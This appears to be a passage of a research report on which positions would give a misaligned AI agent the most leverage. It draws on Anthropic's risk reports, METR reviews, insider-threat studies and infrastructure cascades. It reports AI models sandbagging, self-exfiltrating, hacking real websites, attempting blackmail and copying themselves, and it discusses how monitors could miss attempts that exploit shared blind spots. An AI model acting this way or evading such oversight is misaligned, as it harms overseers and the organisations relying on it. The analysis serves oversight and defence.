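| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with probability included | Included in the previous column | Likely |

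Leverage takes account of checks, so it affects *U* as well as *H*. Anthropic's reassurance about unknown pervasive misalignment comes mainly from *P*, because the company thinks such misalignment is very unlikely but is only moderately confident that safeguards would stop a model that had it. The rating can therefore be low even when some positions have very high leverage.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the claim is true, a lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that little or none is taking place, but otherwise the models could be hiding it well. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now and notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it.

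### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic assesses reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. For most reversible threats from internal use, it argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts before it caused a catastrophe, and that many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors its models. It also argues that the monitoring would probably detect at least one attempt and that staff could then limit the damage.

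Even weak monitoring can be useful when an agent makes repeated attempts, because each attempt can give the monitor another chance to catch it. Spot checks work better against harm spread over many actions for the same reason. But if all the attempts exploited the same blind spot, the monitor might catch none of them.

thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice or respond in time. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, so staff might not recognize one more example as a sign of something worse. The company had also overlooked unintended internet access during its evaluations, including three cases in which models hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. This is direct evidence against the assumption that monitoring quickly reveals a problem. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring of everyday internal work, which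 may be better.

Anthropic treats diffuse sandbagging as a separate case because deliberately poor work can be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. It argues that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might still catch it. thezvi thinks staff would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but not poor work caused by a lack of motivation. Both judge the present effects too small to be catastrophic.

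Detecting one attempt out of many is not enough for irreversible threats, because a single success could do permanent harm. Anthropic expects these threats to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a lasting rogue internal deployment, and judges that it would probably prevent a catastrophe by either route. thezvi finds the argument about self-exfiltration unconvincing and sees no reason to assume the consequences would be mild if Model 2 escaped.

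The split partly supports Greenblatt's ranking, which puts rogue internal deployments first and self-exfiltration third. The disagreement is over second place, where Greenblatt puts sabotaged safety work because it could undermine the development of every later system, even though developers might have time to discover the sabotage.

### Internal and external use

Anthropic considers internal use of its models more likely to lead to catastrophe than external use, because it expects external organizations to use them less, and more conservatively, for the kinds of work that create these risks. This judgement supports ranking jobs inside AI companies near the top.

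But Anthropic is less confident about safeguards outside the company. It considers them "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from external use, but generally says "likely" for internal use. In February, Anthropic acknowledged knowing less about how governments and other companies, including competing AI developers, used its models. An agent working for a government could face fewer effective checks than one at Anthropic and so have more leverage, even if government work contributed less to the total risk because it was rarer. The comparison between internal and external use reflects likelihood as well as leverage, so it does not show which individual positions are most dangerous.

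### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's individual claims would have supported "very low" for naturally emerging misalignment through the eight pathways, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

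In one incident, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to recognize. Anthropic also had not reviewed the transcripts of another incident, involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, when it published the report. The higher rating therefore reflects general doubts about the evidence, not a finding that a particular position had become more dangerous.

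A second reason is that Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned as "low", and counts it separately from misalignment that emerges naturally. As thezvi points out, the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic argues that such tampering would be hard to hide and that few people would have a motive for it, but it does not rate the risk as "very low".

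thezvi agrees with the overall rating but rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic may have good answers to the eight pathways because it had them in mind when it designed its safeguards. They are then a poor test of how well those safeguards would handle a threat that nobody had anticipated. thezvi compares this to testing a system on examples its developers have already seen.

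Excluding honest mistakes is another weakness, because an agent can damage safety research unintentionally. thezvi cites the events at OpenAI, including the accidental corruption of the model training process.

A more serious objection is that misalignment may depend on context. Anthropic considers context-dependent misalignment less worrying in some respects than pervasive misalignment, because it would affect fewer situations. thezvi replies that a model might misbehave specifically when it believed it was not being tested, or when it had "the leverage to gain a lot" from doing so. Such a model could behave well for years in minor positions and badly in an important one, so *P* would also depend on the position, and a good record in minor positions would be weak evidence that the model was safe to use in an important one. thezvi raises this as a possibility and does not show that any current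 model behaves this way.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Its level of access and its agreement with the company have varied.

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Bowman and colleagues also published a review by two other Anthropic employees. Both reviews agreed with the report's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

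In February 2026, Anthropic also published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it was already using heavily to write code and generate data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company generally represented its evidence clearly, although some parts would have benefited from further analysis. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) published reviews of both the February version and a version it received on 3 March, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

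METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about automated research and development. Anthropic treats this as a different threat from sabotage, because rapid progress could be dangerous even if AI systems did exactly what people wanted. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. The weak evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff.

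By November, METR had examined the August assessment of the same threat, with much more access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This matters for Greenblatt's ranking because the largest rogue internal deployments become most plausible when AI systems do most AI research. METR did not find that Anthropic had reached that point, but its review weakens the case for treating the danger as distant.

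The review most relevant to sabotage was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could look for gaps in the report's arguments but could not check those arguments against the kind of internal data METR received for the research assessment. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

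Giving METR extensive access does not let everyone else check the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

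These reviews make Anthropic's assessments more credible than the company's unsupported statements would be. But Anthropic still chooses which threats to assess, writes the main arguments and controls much of the evidence. Its business also depends on continuing to develop and use the models it is assessing. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept private. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had authority to request an external review of the August report, had not requested one when Anthropic published it.

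## What cases of human insiders show about access

Employees and contractors have misused their access many times, and investigators have recorded the damage, which is not true of most of the harms that Greenblatt and Anthropic rank. The main collection of cases comes from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT and the US Secret Service began studying insiders together in the early 2000s.

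### Sabotage by employees

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002 at organizations in US critical infrastructure sectors. In each one, a current or former employee or contractor deliberately misused access to an organization's computers, mainly to damage the organization or harm a particular person. The researchers found the incidents through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and excluded those in which the insider mainly wanted money or information. They then read case files, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and traced each incident back from the damage to when the insider first thought of it.

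Of the insiders, 86% had technical jobs. System administrators, who manage an organization's computers and user accounts, made up 38%, and programmers 21%. When employers hired these insiders, they gave 57% of them administrator access and another 33% some other privileged access, which lets a person do things ordinary users cannot.

These shares support only the claim that people who sabotaged computers had usually held wide powers over them. They do not show that administrators are more likely than other staff to turn against an employer, because nobody counted the administrators who never did. Leaving out fraud and theft probably also removed many cases involving non-technical staff.

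About 81% of the organizations lost money, and the reported losses ranged from $500 to tens of millions of dollars. The loss was $20,000 or less for 42% of the organizations and more than $1 million for about 11%. Nine in ten of the insiders had started with privileged access, so privileged access alone cannot explain why the losses varied so much.

Some of the worst outcomes occurred where one person controlled both the working copy of important software or data and its backups. At a defence manufacturer, an administrator who had built and run the network alone also held the only backup of the software that ran the production process. Losing that software cost the company more than $10 million and led to about 80 layoffs. At another organization, a lead developer had the only copy of a program's source code and deleted it after being demoted. Recovering it took several months. O'Reilly's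 *Insider IT Sabotage* describes a former administrator who permanently erased 18 months of cancer research.

The study is less useful for judging how long sabotage can stay hidden. Most organizations noticed the sabotage only when data looked wrong or a system stopped working. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71% of the incidents. Sabotage that broke nothing obvious might never have reached a court or a newspaper. Keeney and colleagues also warn that organizations may conceal incidents, even from the police. The cases are therefore much better evidence about concentrated harm than about diffuse harm.

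By 2021, CERT had gathered a larger collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, which Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) used for the seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. Most of the saboteurs again had technical jobs, as did more than half of those who stole confidential information. But in every incident a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so the collection still leaves out insiders who successfully concealed what they did.

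The original sample is also old and narrower than the study's title suggests. Information technology and telecommunications accounted for 63% of the organizations, and none were in energy, water or transport, so the sample offers little direct evidence about what an insider could do to a power grid.

### Access that employers had lost track of

Only 43% of the insiders in the 2005 study had authorized access when they attacked, and 59% had already left the organization. In 26% of the cases the employer had neglected to disable a former employee's access. In another 31% the employer had disabled it and the insider got in anyway.

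*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examines the 30 cases with the fullest records. In 75% of them, the insider had created ways into the systems that the employer did not know about. Managers had also forgotten access they had approved themselves, such as a password they had shared with a developer during a busy period. An official list of permissions can therefore understate what a person or an AI agent is able to reach.

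Moore and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust an employee monitor that person less and so discover fewer warning signs. The lack of warning signs seems to justify their trust, and they monitor even less. An organization could fall into the same trap with an agent that has worked well for months, especially if checking its work is expensive. Moore and colleagues caution that comparing cases like these explains how incidents develop but does not support confident generalizations about other organizations.

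### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for the department that ran San Francisco's government computer network. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), all the network engineers had access to the settings of the city's new fibre-optic network when work on it began. By the spring of 2007, only Childs could administer it, so nobody else could fix faults, change settings or connect further departments.

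Childs's manager knew this and let it continue. The manager considered Childs hard-working, needed the network finished and feared that a confrontation would slow the work. The danger was already apparent in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away and the other engineer on the project could not help. Childs later refused a direct instruction to share access with that engineer. When his department warned of layoffs in 2008, Childs told a colleague, "I have the keys to the kingdom", a remark he later described as a joke about his skill.

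On 9 July 2008, managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them incorrect ones. Police arrested him three days later, and on 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor. The network, which more than 65 departments used, ran without an outage during those 12 days, but nobody could maintain or update it. The city postponed work on a building's power supply because a loss of power could have severely disrupted its computer services. It paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network, and its own staff spent time worth $220,000 regaining access. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services. The trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution.

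Childs said he acted to protect the network because his managers were too lax about security. The prosecution argued that he wanted to protect his job. If his explanation was sincere, he caused the lockout without wanting to harm the city. An agent could do something similar if it pursued a system's security so single-mindedly that it shut out the people responsible for the system.

Childs had leverage mainly because nobody else had his access. Within days of recovering control, the city began to run the network as a team project. By the time of the trial, a new principal engineer and several colleagues had administrative access, and a shared server held a backup of the settings. The new principal engineer could change the network, as Childs could, but could not keep the city from controlling it. An organization that deploys AI agents can sometimes reduce an agent's leverage in the same way,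 by making sure that people can still run the system themselves, without taking away any permission the agent needs.

### Leaks, where reading is enough

An insider can leak secrets without controlling any systems. Pistillo and colleagues list Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to classified files, and Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who had access to the identities of covert US agents. Both read secret material as part of their work. Pistillo and colleagues also list Edward Snowden, who had access to classified information as a contractor for the National Security Agency.

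The harm from a leak is also harder to reverse. San Francisco regained its network when Childs handed over the passwords, but a government cannot make a published document secret again or make a foreign intelligence service forget a name. Leaks can also be much harder to notice than lockouts. Pistillo and colleagues point out that some insiders concealed their actions for decades, citing Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed counterintelligence information to a foreign state.

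Requiring approval for every change to a system would not have stopped these people, because they did not need to change anything. The relevant limits are those on how much one person or agent can read and whether they can send it elsewhere. Where those limits are loose, even a read-only position in government can give an agent very high leverage.

### Separation of duties and two-person approval

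Separation of duties means dividing a task among several people so that no one can misuse it alone. A common version is the two-person rule, which requires two people to take part in a task before it can go ahead. Banks use it when they require two officials to sign a large cheque. In software development, a programmer writes a change and someone else has to review it before release.

Shared access would have protected San Francisco from the lockout, but each engineer could still have damaged the network alone. Requiring two people to approve an action prevents damage by one person, but lets either of them block the work by refusing. An organization that relies on one critical system may need several people who can operate it, and a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions.

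Gardner and colleagues identify several weaknesses in these arrangements. Staff can easily get around a separation that exists only as a written policy, so the computer system should enforce it. Administrators often design those controls and approve changes to them, so more than one administrator should be involved, and someone else should hold the records of their actions. People also tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs, and small organizations may not have enough staff to divide the work.

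Collusion can defeat the rule entirely, although Gardner and colleagues argue that people are generally less likely to commit a crime if they have to find a partner. In one of CERT's cases, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. One insider took the payment in the car park and another processed the application inside.

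There is little evidence about how well separation of duties works. Keeney and colleagues recommend the two-person rule because sabotage would then require several people to cooperate. The argument is sound, but they did not compare organizations that used the rule with similar ones that did not. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the case records rarely showed whether countermeasures worked, and that the research taught them far more about what organizations should avoid than about what they should do. They based their recommendations on expert opinion.

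Individual cases offer some support. At a company that managed prescription benefits, an administrator who feared losing her job planted code that would have wiped information from more than 70 servers, including a database of dangerous drug interactions. Another administrator, who had enough access and knowledge to recognize the problem, found the code while investigating an error, and security staff disabled it before it could do this damage. But the discovery was accidental and came 14 months after the first administrator created the code. A formal review before the change took effect might have caught it much sooner, or the reviewer might have approved it without looking closely.

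### The case for treating AI models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should extend its safeguards against human insiders to cover risks from AI models. They say insider risk has two elements: authorized access to important resources, and actions that can damage national security. AI models on classified military networks already have such access. As evidence for the second element, they rely mainly on experiments in which models disclosed information without permission, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They match these behaviours to existing categories of insider harm, such as leaks, cyber threats and theft.

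The first element is much better established than the second. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour in an adversarial test may not predict its behaviour in deployment. However, the first element matters more for comparing leverage.

The gap that Pistillo and colleagues find is partly one of wording. A 2017 defence law and a Defense Department instruction refer to an insider as "a person", and the security rules for government contractors refer to "personnel". Programmes built on these definitions may not cover AI models. They add that a model could therefore pose a greater risk than a human with the same access, because agencies already vet and monitor the human.

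This wording is good evidence of a gap in insider programmes, but it does not prove that agencies leave their models unmonitored. General computer security rules might provide some of the same protection. They might also miss a model that takes permitted actions for the wrong reasons, which is the kind of problem insider programmes exist to address.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions of their intended use, monitoring them continuously and blocking misaligned actions promptly. They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from access. These measures roughly match the vetting, monitoring and withdrawal of clearance used for human staff. Vetting is the least certain match, because investigators can examine a person's past conduct, but a new model has almost no past outside its tests.

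### Where the comparison breaks down

Separation of duties depends on people making independent decisions. Suppose any given engineer has a 1% chance of approving a harmful change. If two engineers decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If two copies of the same model review the change instead, and share the flaw that leads to approval, the chance that both approve it stays close to 1%. The copies would not need to conspire, whereas the clerk who sold driving licences had to recruit accomplices and share the risk with them.

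A disgruntled administrator usually endangers one employer, but a model with a hidden flaw might hold hundreds of positions in different organizations at once, and it would have the same flaw in each. The leverage of any one position therefore understates what the model could do across all of them.

AI agents also differ from human insiders in speed. People who commit sabotage often give their employers time to notice. In the 2005 study, 80% of the insiders had already behaved in ways that worried someone, and in 31% of the cases another person knew something about the insider's plans or activities. An agent can take many actions in the time a person needs for one, so it could do more harm between two reviews. It also doesn't show warning signs such as lateness or quarrels with colleagues, so its supervisors would have to look for different ones.

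Human motives are also a poor guide to how a misaligned agent would behave. Revenge played a part in 84% of the incidents, and the most common trigger was losing a job. An employer can take extra care around a dismissal, but there is no reason to expect a misaligned agent to become dangerous at the same moments.

Criminal punishment does not apply to agents either. Prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders, and courts sent 42% of those convicted to prison, for an average of a year. The threat of punishment evidently did not stop these people, 85% of whom had not considered how severe the consequences could be, but it may have stopped many others who never appeared in the study. Prison cannot deter an agent, but the prospect of detection might, if the agent expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it and either would interfere with its goals.

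### Where agents are easier to control

An organization can record everything an agent does through its tools, including every file it opens and every command it runs. No employer could watch a person that closely both at work and at home. System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, but 76% of the insiders had tried to conceal their identity or actions. Some did so by altering the logs, so an agent's records are trustworthy only if the agent cannot change them.

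Someone also has to read the records in time. In most of the 2005 cases, logs helped explain the damage afterward. Gardner and colleagues warn that logging all network activity is not enough to protect an organization, and they recommend combining information from several sources to find suspicious patterns. The volume of agents' activity could make this harder, and if an organization used another copy of the same model to read the logs, the problem of shared flaws would return.

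Organizations can also cut off an agent more completely than a person. A dismissed administrator leaves with knowledge of the systems and perhaps a few passwords, which helps explain why so many of the insiders attacked after they left. An agent that stops running cannot do anything further. This advantage disappears if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, created access that nobody knows about or started a harmful process.

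An agent's leverage also depends on whether the organization can manage without it. San Francisco could remove Childs from his job in a single meeting, but it took 12 days to regain control of the network. If only one agent can run an essential system, operators may hesitate to shut that agent down even when they have good reason to.

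## How failures spread between systems that depend on each other

A misaligned agent could harm organizations that have never deployed it. Many organizations rely on the same power grid, cloud company or security software, so a failure at one of these suppliers can disrupt all of them. The insiders in CERT's sabotage cases, by contrast, mainly damaged their own employers. Records of past outages and mathematical models of dependence give some idea of how far the damage from one position could spread.

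### Four kinds of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four kinds of dependency between infrastructures in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions and examples for a course on health care systems:

- Physical: one system needs something material that another produces. A coal-fired power station needs a railway to deliver its coal.
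- Cyber: a system depends on information that reaches it through computer and communications networks. Railways, for example, use computers to manage the movement of goods wagons.
- Geographic: systems are so close together that one local event can damage them all. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable run under the same bridge, an explosion there could cut both.
- Logical: the connection is of some other kind, often a human decision. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on their summer holidays and the roads become congested.

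Two systems are interdependent if each depends on the other. For example, if a power station burns coal delivered by a railway that runs on the station's electricity, a power cut could delay coal deliveries and worsen the electricity shortage.

An AI agent works on software and data, so a failure it caused would reach other organizations mainly through cyber dependencies. Logical dependencies matter more for agents that advise people, because a ministry that acts on an agent's forecast can affect companies that have no connection to the ministry's computers. Researchers know least about logical dependencies. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts treat them as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include them in their assessments.

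Systems can also fail together without one causing the other to fail. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes cascades from common-cause failures, in which several infrastructures fail at the same time for the same reason. The explosion under the bridge is one example of a common-cause failure. *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* (Klaver and Luiijf) adds that organizations thousands of kilometres apart can be affected in a similar way if they use the same vulnerable software.

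According to *How to build a sovereign network?* (2025), network operators tend to buy from only one or two manufacturers because bulk purchases are cheaper and the equipment works together more easily. A design flaw or security weakness at one manufacturer can then disable all of its components at once.

### Which sectors start cascades

Few researchers have collected data on real cascades. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions around the world, compiled from news reports up to June 2009. The same five researchers also analysed news reports for *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011). They found that cascades were not rare, although experts had assumed they were. The cascades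 followed a small number of one-way paths centred on energy and telecommunications, and people stopped most cascades quickly.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a similar pattern in data from media reports. Most of the reported cascades began in energy or in information and communications technology, and they mainly affected other sectors. They rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps from the original failure. The failures spread in one direction, which suggests that sectors such as transport, finance and health mostly receive failures and seldom pass them back.

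In 2004, a broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site in Rome, cutting its main power supply and preventing the backup generators from starting. Fiumicino Airport had to close its check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices suffered delays, and the local power distributor could no longer monitor and control its network remotely. All of these organizations depended directly on the flooded site, so the failure did great damage even though it spread only one step.

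The number of organizations that rely directly on a system is therefore more useful for comparing positions than the length of the chain of dependencies behind it. An agent at a telecommunications company has more routes to other sectors than an equally privileged agent at an airport.

However, news reports are an imperfect record. Journalists are more likely to notice a citywide blackout than a small data error that spreads between companies, and they may not learn what started a failure. The evidence is also old, and the 2010 study's data end before most organizations moved much of their work to cloud services. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) points out that a cloud platform consists of many interdependent services, so engineers may have to trace a chain of faults before they can repair an outage. Other dependencies are easy to overlook, such as electricity networks' need for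 precise time signals (Klaver and Luiijf).

Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That conclusion does not easily apply to failures caused by misaligned agents. Staff may have stopped most past cascades quickly because the failures were obvious and nobody was trying to prolong them.

### The inoperability input-output model

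Researchers use the inoperability input-output model to estimate each sector's inoperability, the fraction of its normal function it has lost, after a failure has spread. The model adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which treats an economy as a set of sectors that use one another's goods to produce their own, as *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Hurricane Impact on Regional Workforce Productivity* explains. Haimes and Jiang introduced the adaptation, which tracks inoperability instead of goods, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. Crowther and Haimes (2005) applied it to risk assessment and used it to estimate the economic losses from cascades.

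The equation is

*q* = *Aq* + *c*,

where *q* is a list of each sector's total loss of function, *c* is a list of the losses that the initial shock causes directly, and *A* is a table of how strongly the sectors depend on each other. Each entry in *A* gives the fraction of one sector's loss that passes directly to another. A sector's total loss is therefore its own share of the initial shock plus whatever it inherits from the sectors it depends on.

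In an invented example, a bank loses half of whatever a cloud service loses, and a hospital loses 0.3 of the cloud service's loss plus 0.2 of the bank's. If the cloud service loses 10% of its function, the bank loses 0.5 × 10% = 5%, and the hospital loses 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 4%. A 10% loss at the hospital does not spread, because neither of the others depends on it.

| Where a 10% shock starts | Cloud service's loss | Bank's loss | Hospital's loss |
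|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Bank | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Hospital | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Of the hospital's 4% loss in the first row, 3 percentage points come directly from the cloud service and 1 comes through the bank. In larger systems, these indirect effects are hard to add up by hand. Rearranging the equation gives *q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*, where *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1). A computer can use this form to calculate all the direct and indirect losses together.

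A supplier is more important when more organizations depend on it and when they can't easily replace it. If 100 banks depended on the cloud service as the first bank does, each would still lose 5%, but the failure would affect 100 banks instead of one. If the original bank could switch most of its work to another cloud service, so that it lost only a tenth of what the failing service lost, its loss would fall to 1% and the hospital's to 3.2%.

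Losses are larger when systems depend on each other. Suppose the cloud service also lost 0.2 of whatever the bank lost. The initial 10% shock would then lead to losses of 11.1% at the cloud service, 5.6% at the bank and 4.4% at the hospital. Such loops may matter less in practice, given the one-way paths that van Eeten and colleagues found.

The model also partly explains why cascades seldom travel far. If each system in a chain loses half of what the previous one lost, a 10% shock shrinks to about 0.3% after five steps. Real cascades also stop because people intervene, which the basic equation leaves out.

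### How recovery time changes the losses

The basic model doesn't show how losses change over time, so researchers have developed dynamic versions, including the one in *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025). In a simple version for a single sector, repairs remove a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining loss each day. If the sector starts with a 10% loss and *k* is 0.5, the loss is 5% the next day and 2.5% the day after. The daily losses add up to 10 ÷ 0.5, the equivalent of 20 days at a 1% loss. If *k* is only 0.1, the total is 100 such days, so the same initial shock does five times as much damage when repairs are this slow.

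Harm can also grow while people work on a repair. Stergiopoulos and colleagues rate a failure's effect on a scale from 1 to 9 and model it as growing slowly, steadily or rapidly. A failure that would reach 8 after two weeks would be at about 2.8, 4 or 5.3 after 12 hours, depending on how fast it grew. People may therefore have very different amounts of time to limit the harm from two positions with the same worst outcome.

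*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) applies related ideas to AI by simulating the compromise of an AI supplier whose customers are banks. A few suppliers served a large majority of the banks, so a problem at one supplier became a problem for the whole system. Each extra period of delay in fixing the fault added more to the worst losses than the one before. The banks were artificial, so the size of the losses depends on the simulation's assumptions. The degree of concentration is more plausible, since financial supervisors have expressed concern about the same pattern among real cloud and AI suppliers.

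### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for threats. On 19 July 2024 it distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, grounding commercial flights and interrupting hospital care. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US government's audit agency, attributes the outage to human error and describes it as potentially one of the largest in history.

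Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. The true number was higher, because Microsoft counted only customers who had chosen to share crash reports, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. The share of computers is a poor measure of the outage because Falcon's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, and many other people depended on their computers.

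Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effects on American hospitals by checking whether their online services responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly connected to patient care, including systems for viewing medical records and scans and for monitoring fetuses. In one set of checks, they recorded 128 disruptions on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, which makes coincidence unlikely. They could not tell from outside whether hospital staff had found ways to keep working, so the figures measure lost services better than harm to patients.

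Recovery was quick in most places but uneven. Staff needed direct access to each computer to repair it. About 58% of the hospital services recovered within six hours, while nearly 8% were unavailable for more than 48 hours. Within a week, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected computers were working again, according to SecurityWeek. Even by Microsoft's low estimate, the remaining 3% could have been about 250,000 computers.

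### The SolarWinds compromise of 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network, possibly as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly released updates that gave the intruders a way into its customers' systems.

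Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The intruders used only a small part of this access. SolarWinds later estimated in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The White House gave a similar count of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as Fox (2021) reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*.

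The smaller figure is a better measure of the damage, while the larger one is closer to the leverage of SolarWinds' position. The larger figure is still too high, because some customers never installed the update and others had no internet connection on the relevant server.

GAO reports that the cybersecurity company FireEye detected an intrusion into its systems in November 2020, months after the updates went out, and later alerted SolarWinds to the problem with Orion. By March 2021 the US government was in the third week of a four-week clean-up, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021). Each of the nine compromised agencies also needed an independent review of its work, and officials expected the last reviews to finish by the end of the month.

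Even then, recovery was uncertain. In 2022, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some networks, SC Magazine reported in *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. Agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. The computers of SolarWinds' customers had kept working throughout, so the customers had no sign of recovery as clear as a hospital had after the CrowdStrike outage, when its computers worked again.

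### Many dependents, few substitutes and slow recovery

The CrowdStrike and SolarWinds incidents each reached thousands of organizations through one trusted monitoring product, Falcon and Orion respectively. Monitoring software needs access to much of what it protects, and customers install its updates because they trust the supplier. This is a reason to rank security monitoring and software delivery highly when the agent works for such a supplier. An agent that reviews code for a company's internal booking system may have the same permissions as one that reviews code for Falcon or Orion, but it can affect far fewer organizations.

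A supplier has more leverage if customers cannot easily replace it. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, processed a large share of America's health transactions when criminals attacked it in February 2024. The attack halted insurance claims and pharmacy processing across the country for weeks, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Pharmacies would have lost much less if they could have switched to another processor immediately. An AI agent would have more leverage operating a cloud service or payment system with few alternatives than operating one whose customers keep a second supplier ready.

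However many systems depend on the one that fails, the harm is greater when recovery is slow. An agent that controls backups or repair tools therefore has more leverage, as the administrator at the defence manufacturer in CERT's collection did.

An agent with few dependents can still do harm. In the invented example, a 10% shock to the hospital doesn't spread to other systems, but it could still kill patients. The model measures how far a loss of function spreads, and people have to judge separately how much each loss matters.

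Suppliers and their customers can reduce this leverage. A supplier can send an update to a few customers first, which would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike fault before it reached millions of computers. This would have helped less against the SolarWinds compromise, because those updates caused no obvious failure for months. Customers can keep a list of the components in their software, so they know within hours whether a problem affects them. They have less control over concentration, because one bank can choose a less popular supplier but can't stop the others from all relying on a single supplier. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* therefore suggests that regulators study limits on dependence on any one supplier, like the limits on how much a bank may lend to one borrower.

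### What the models leave out

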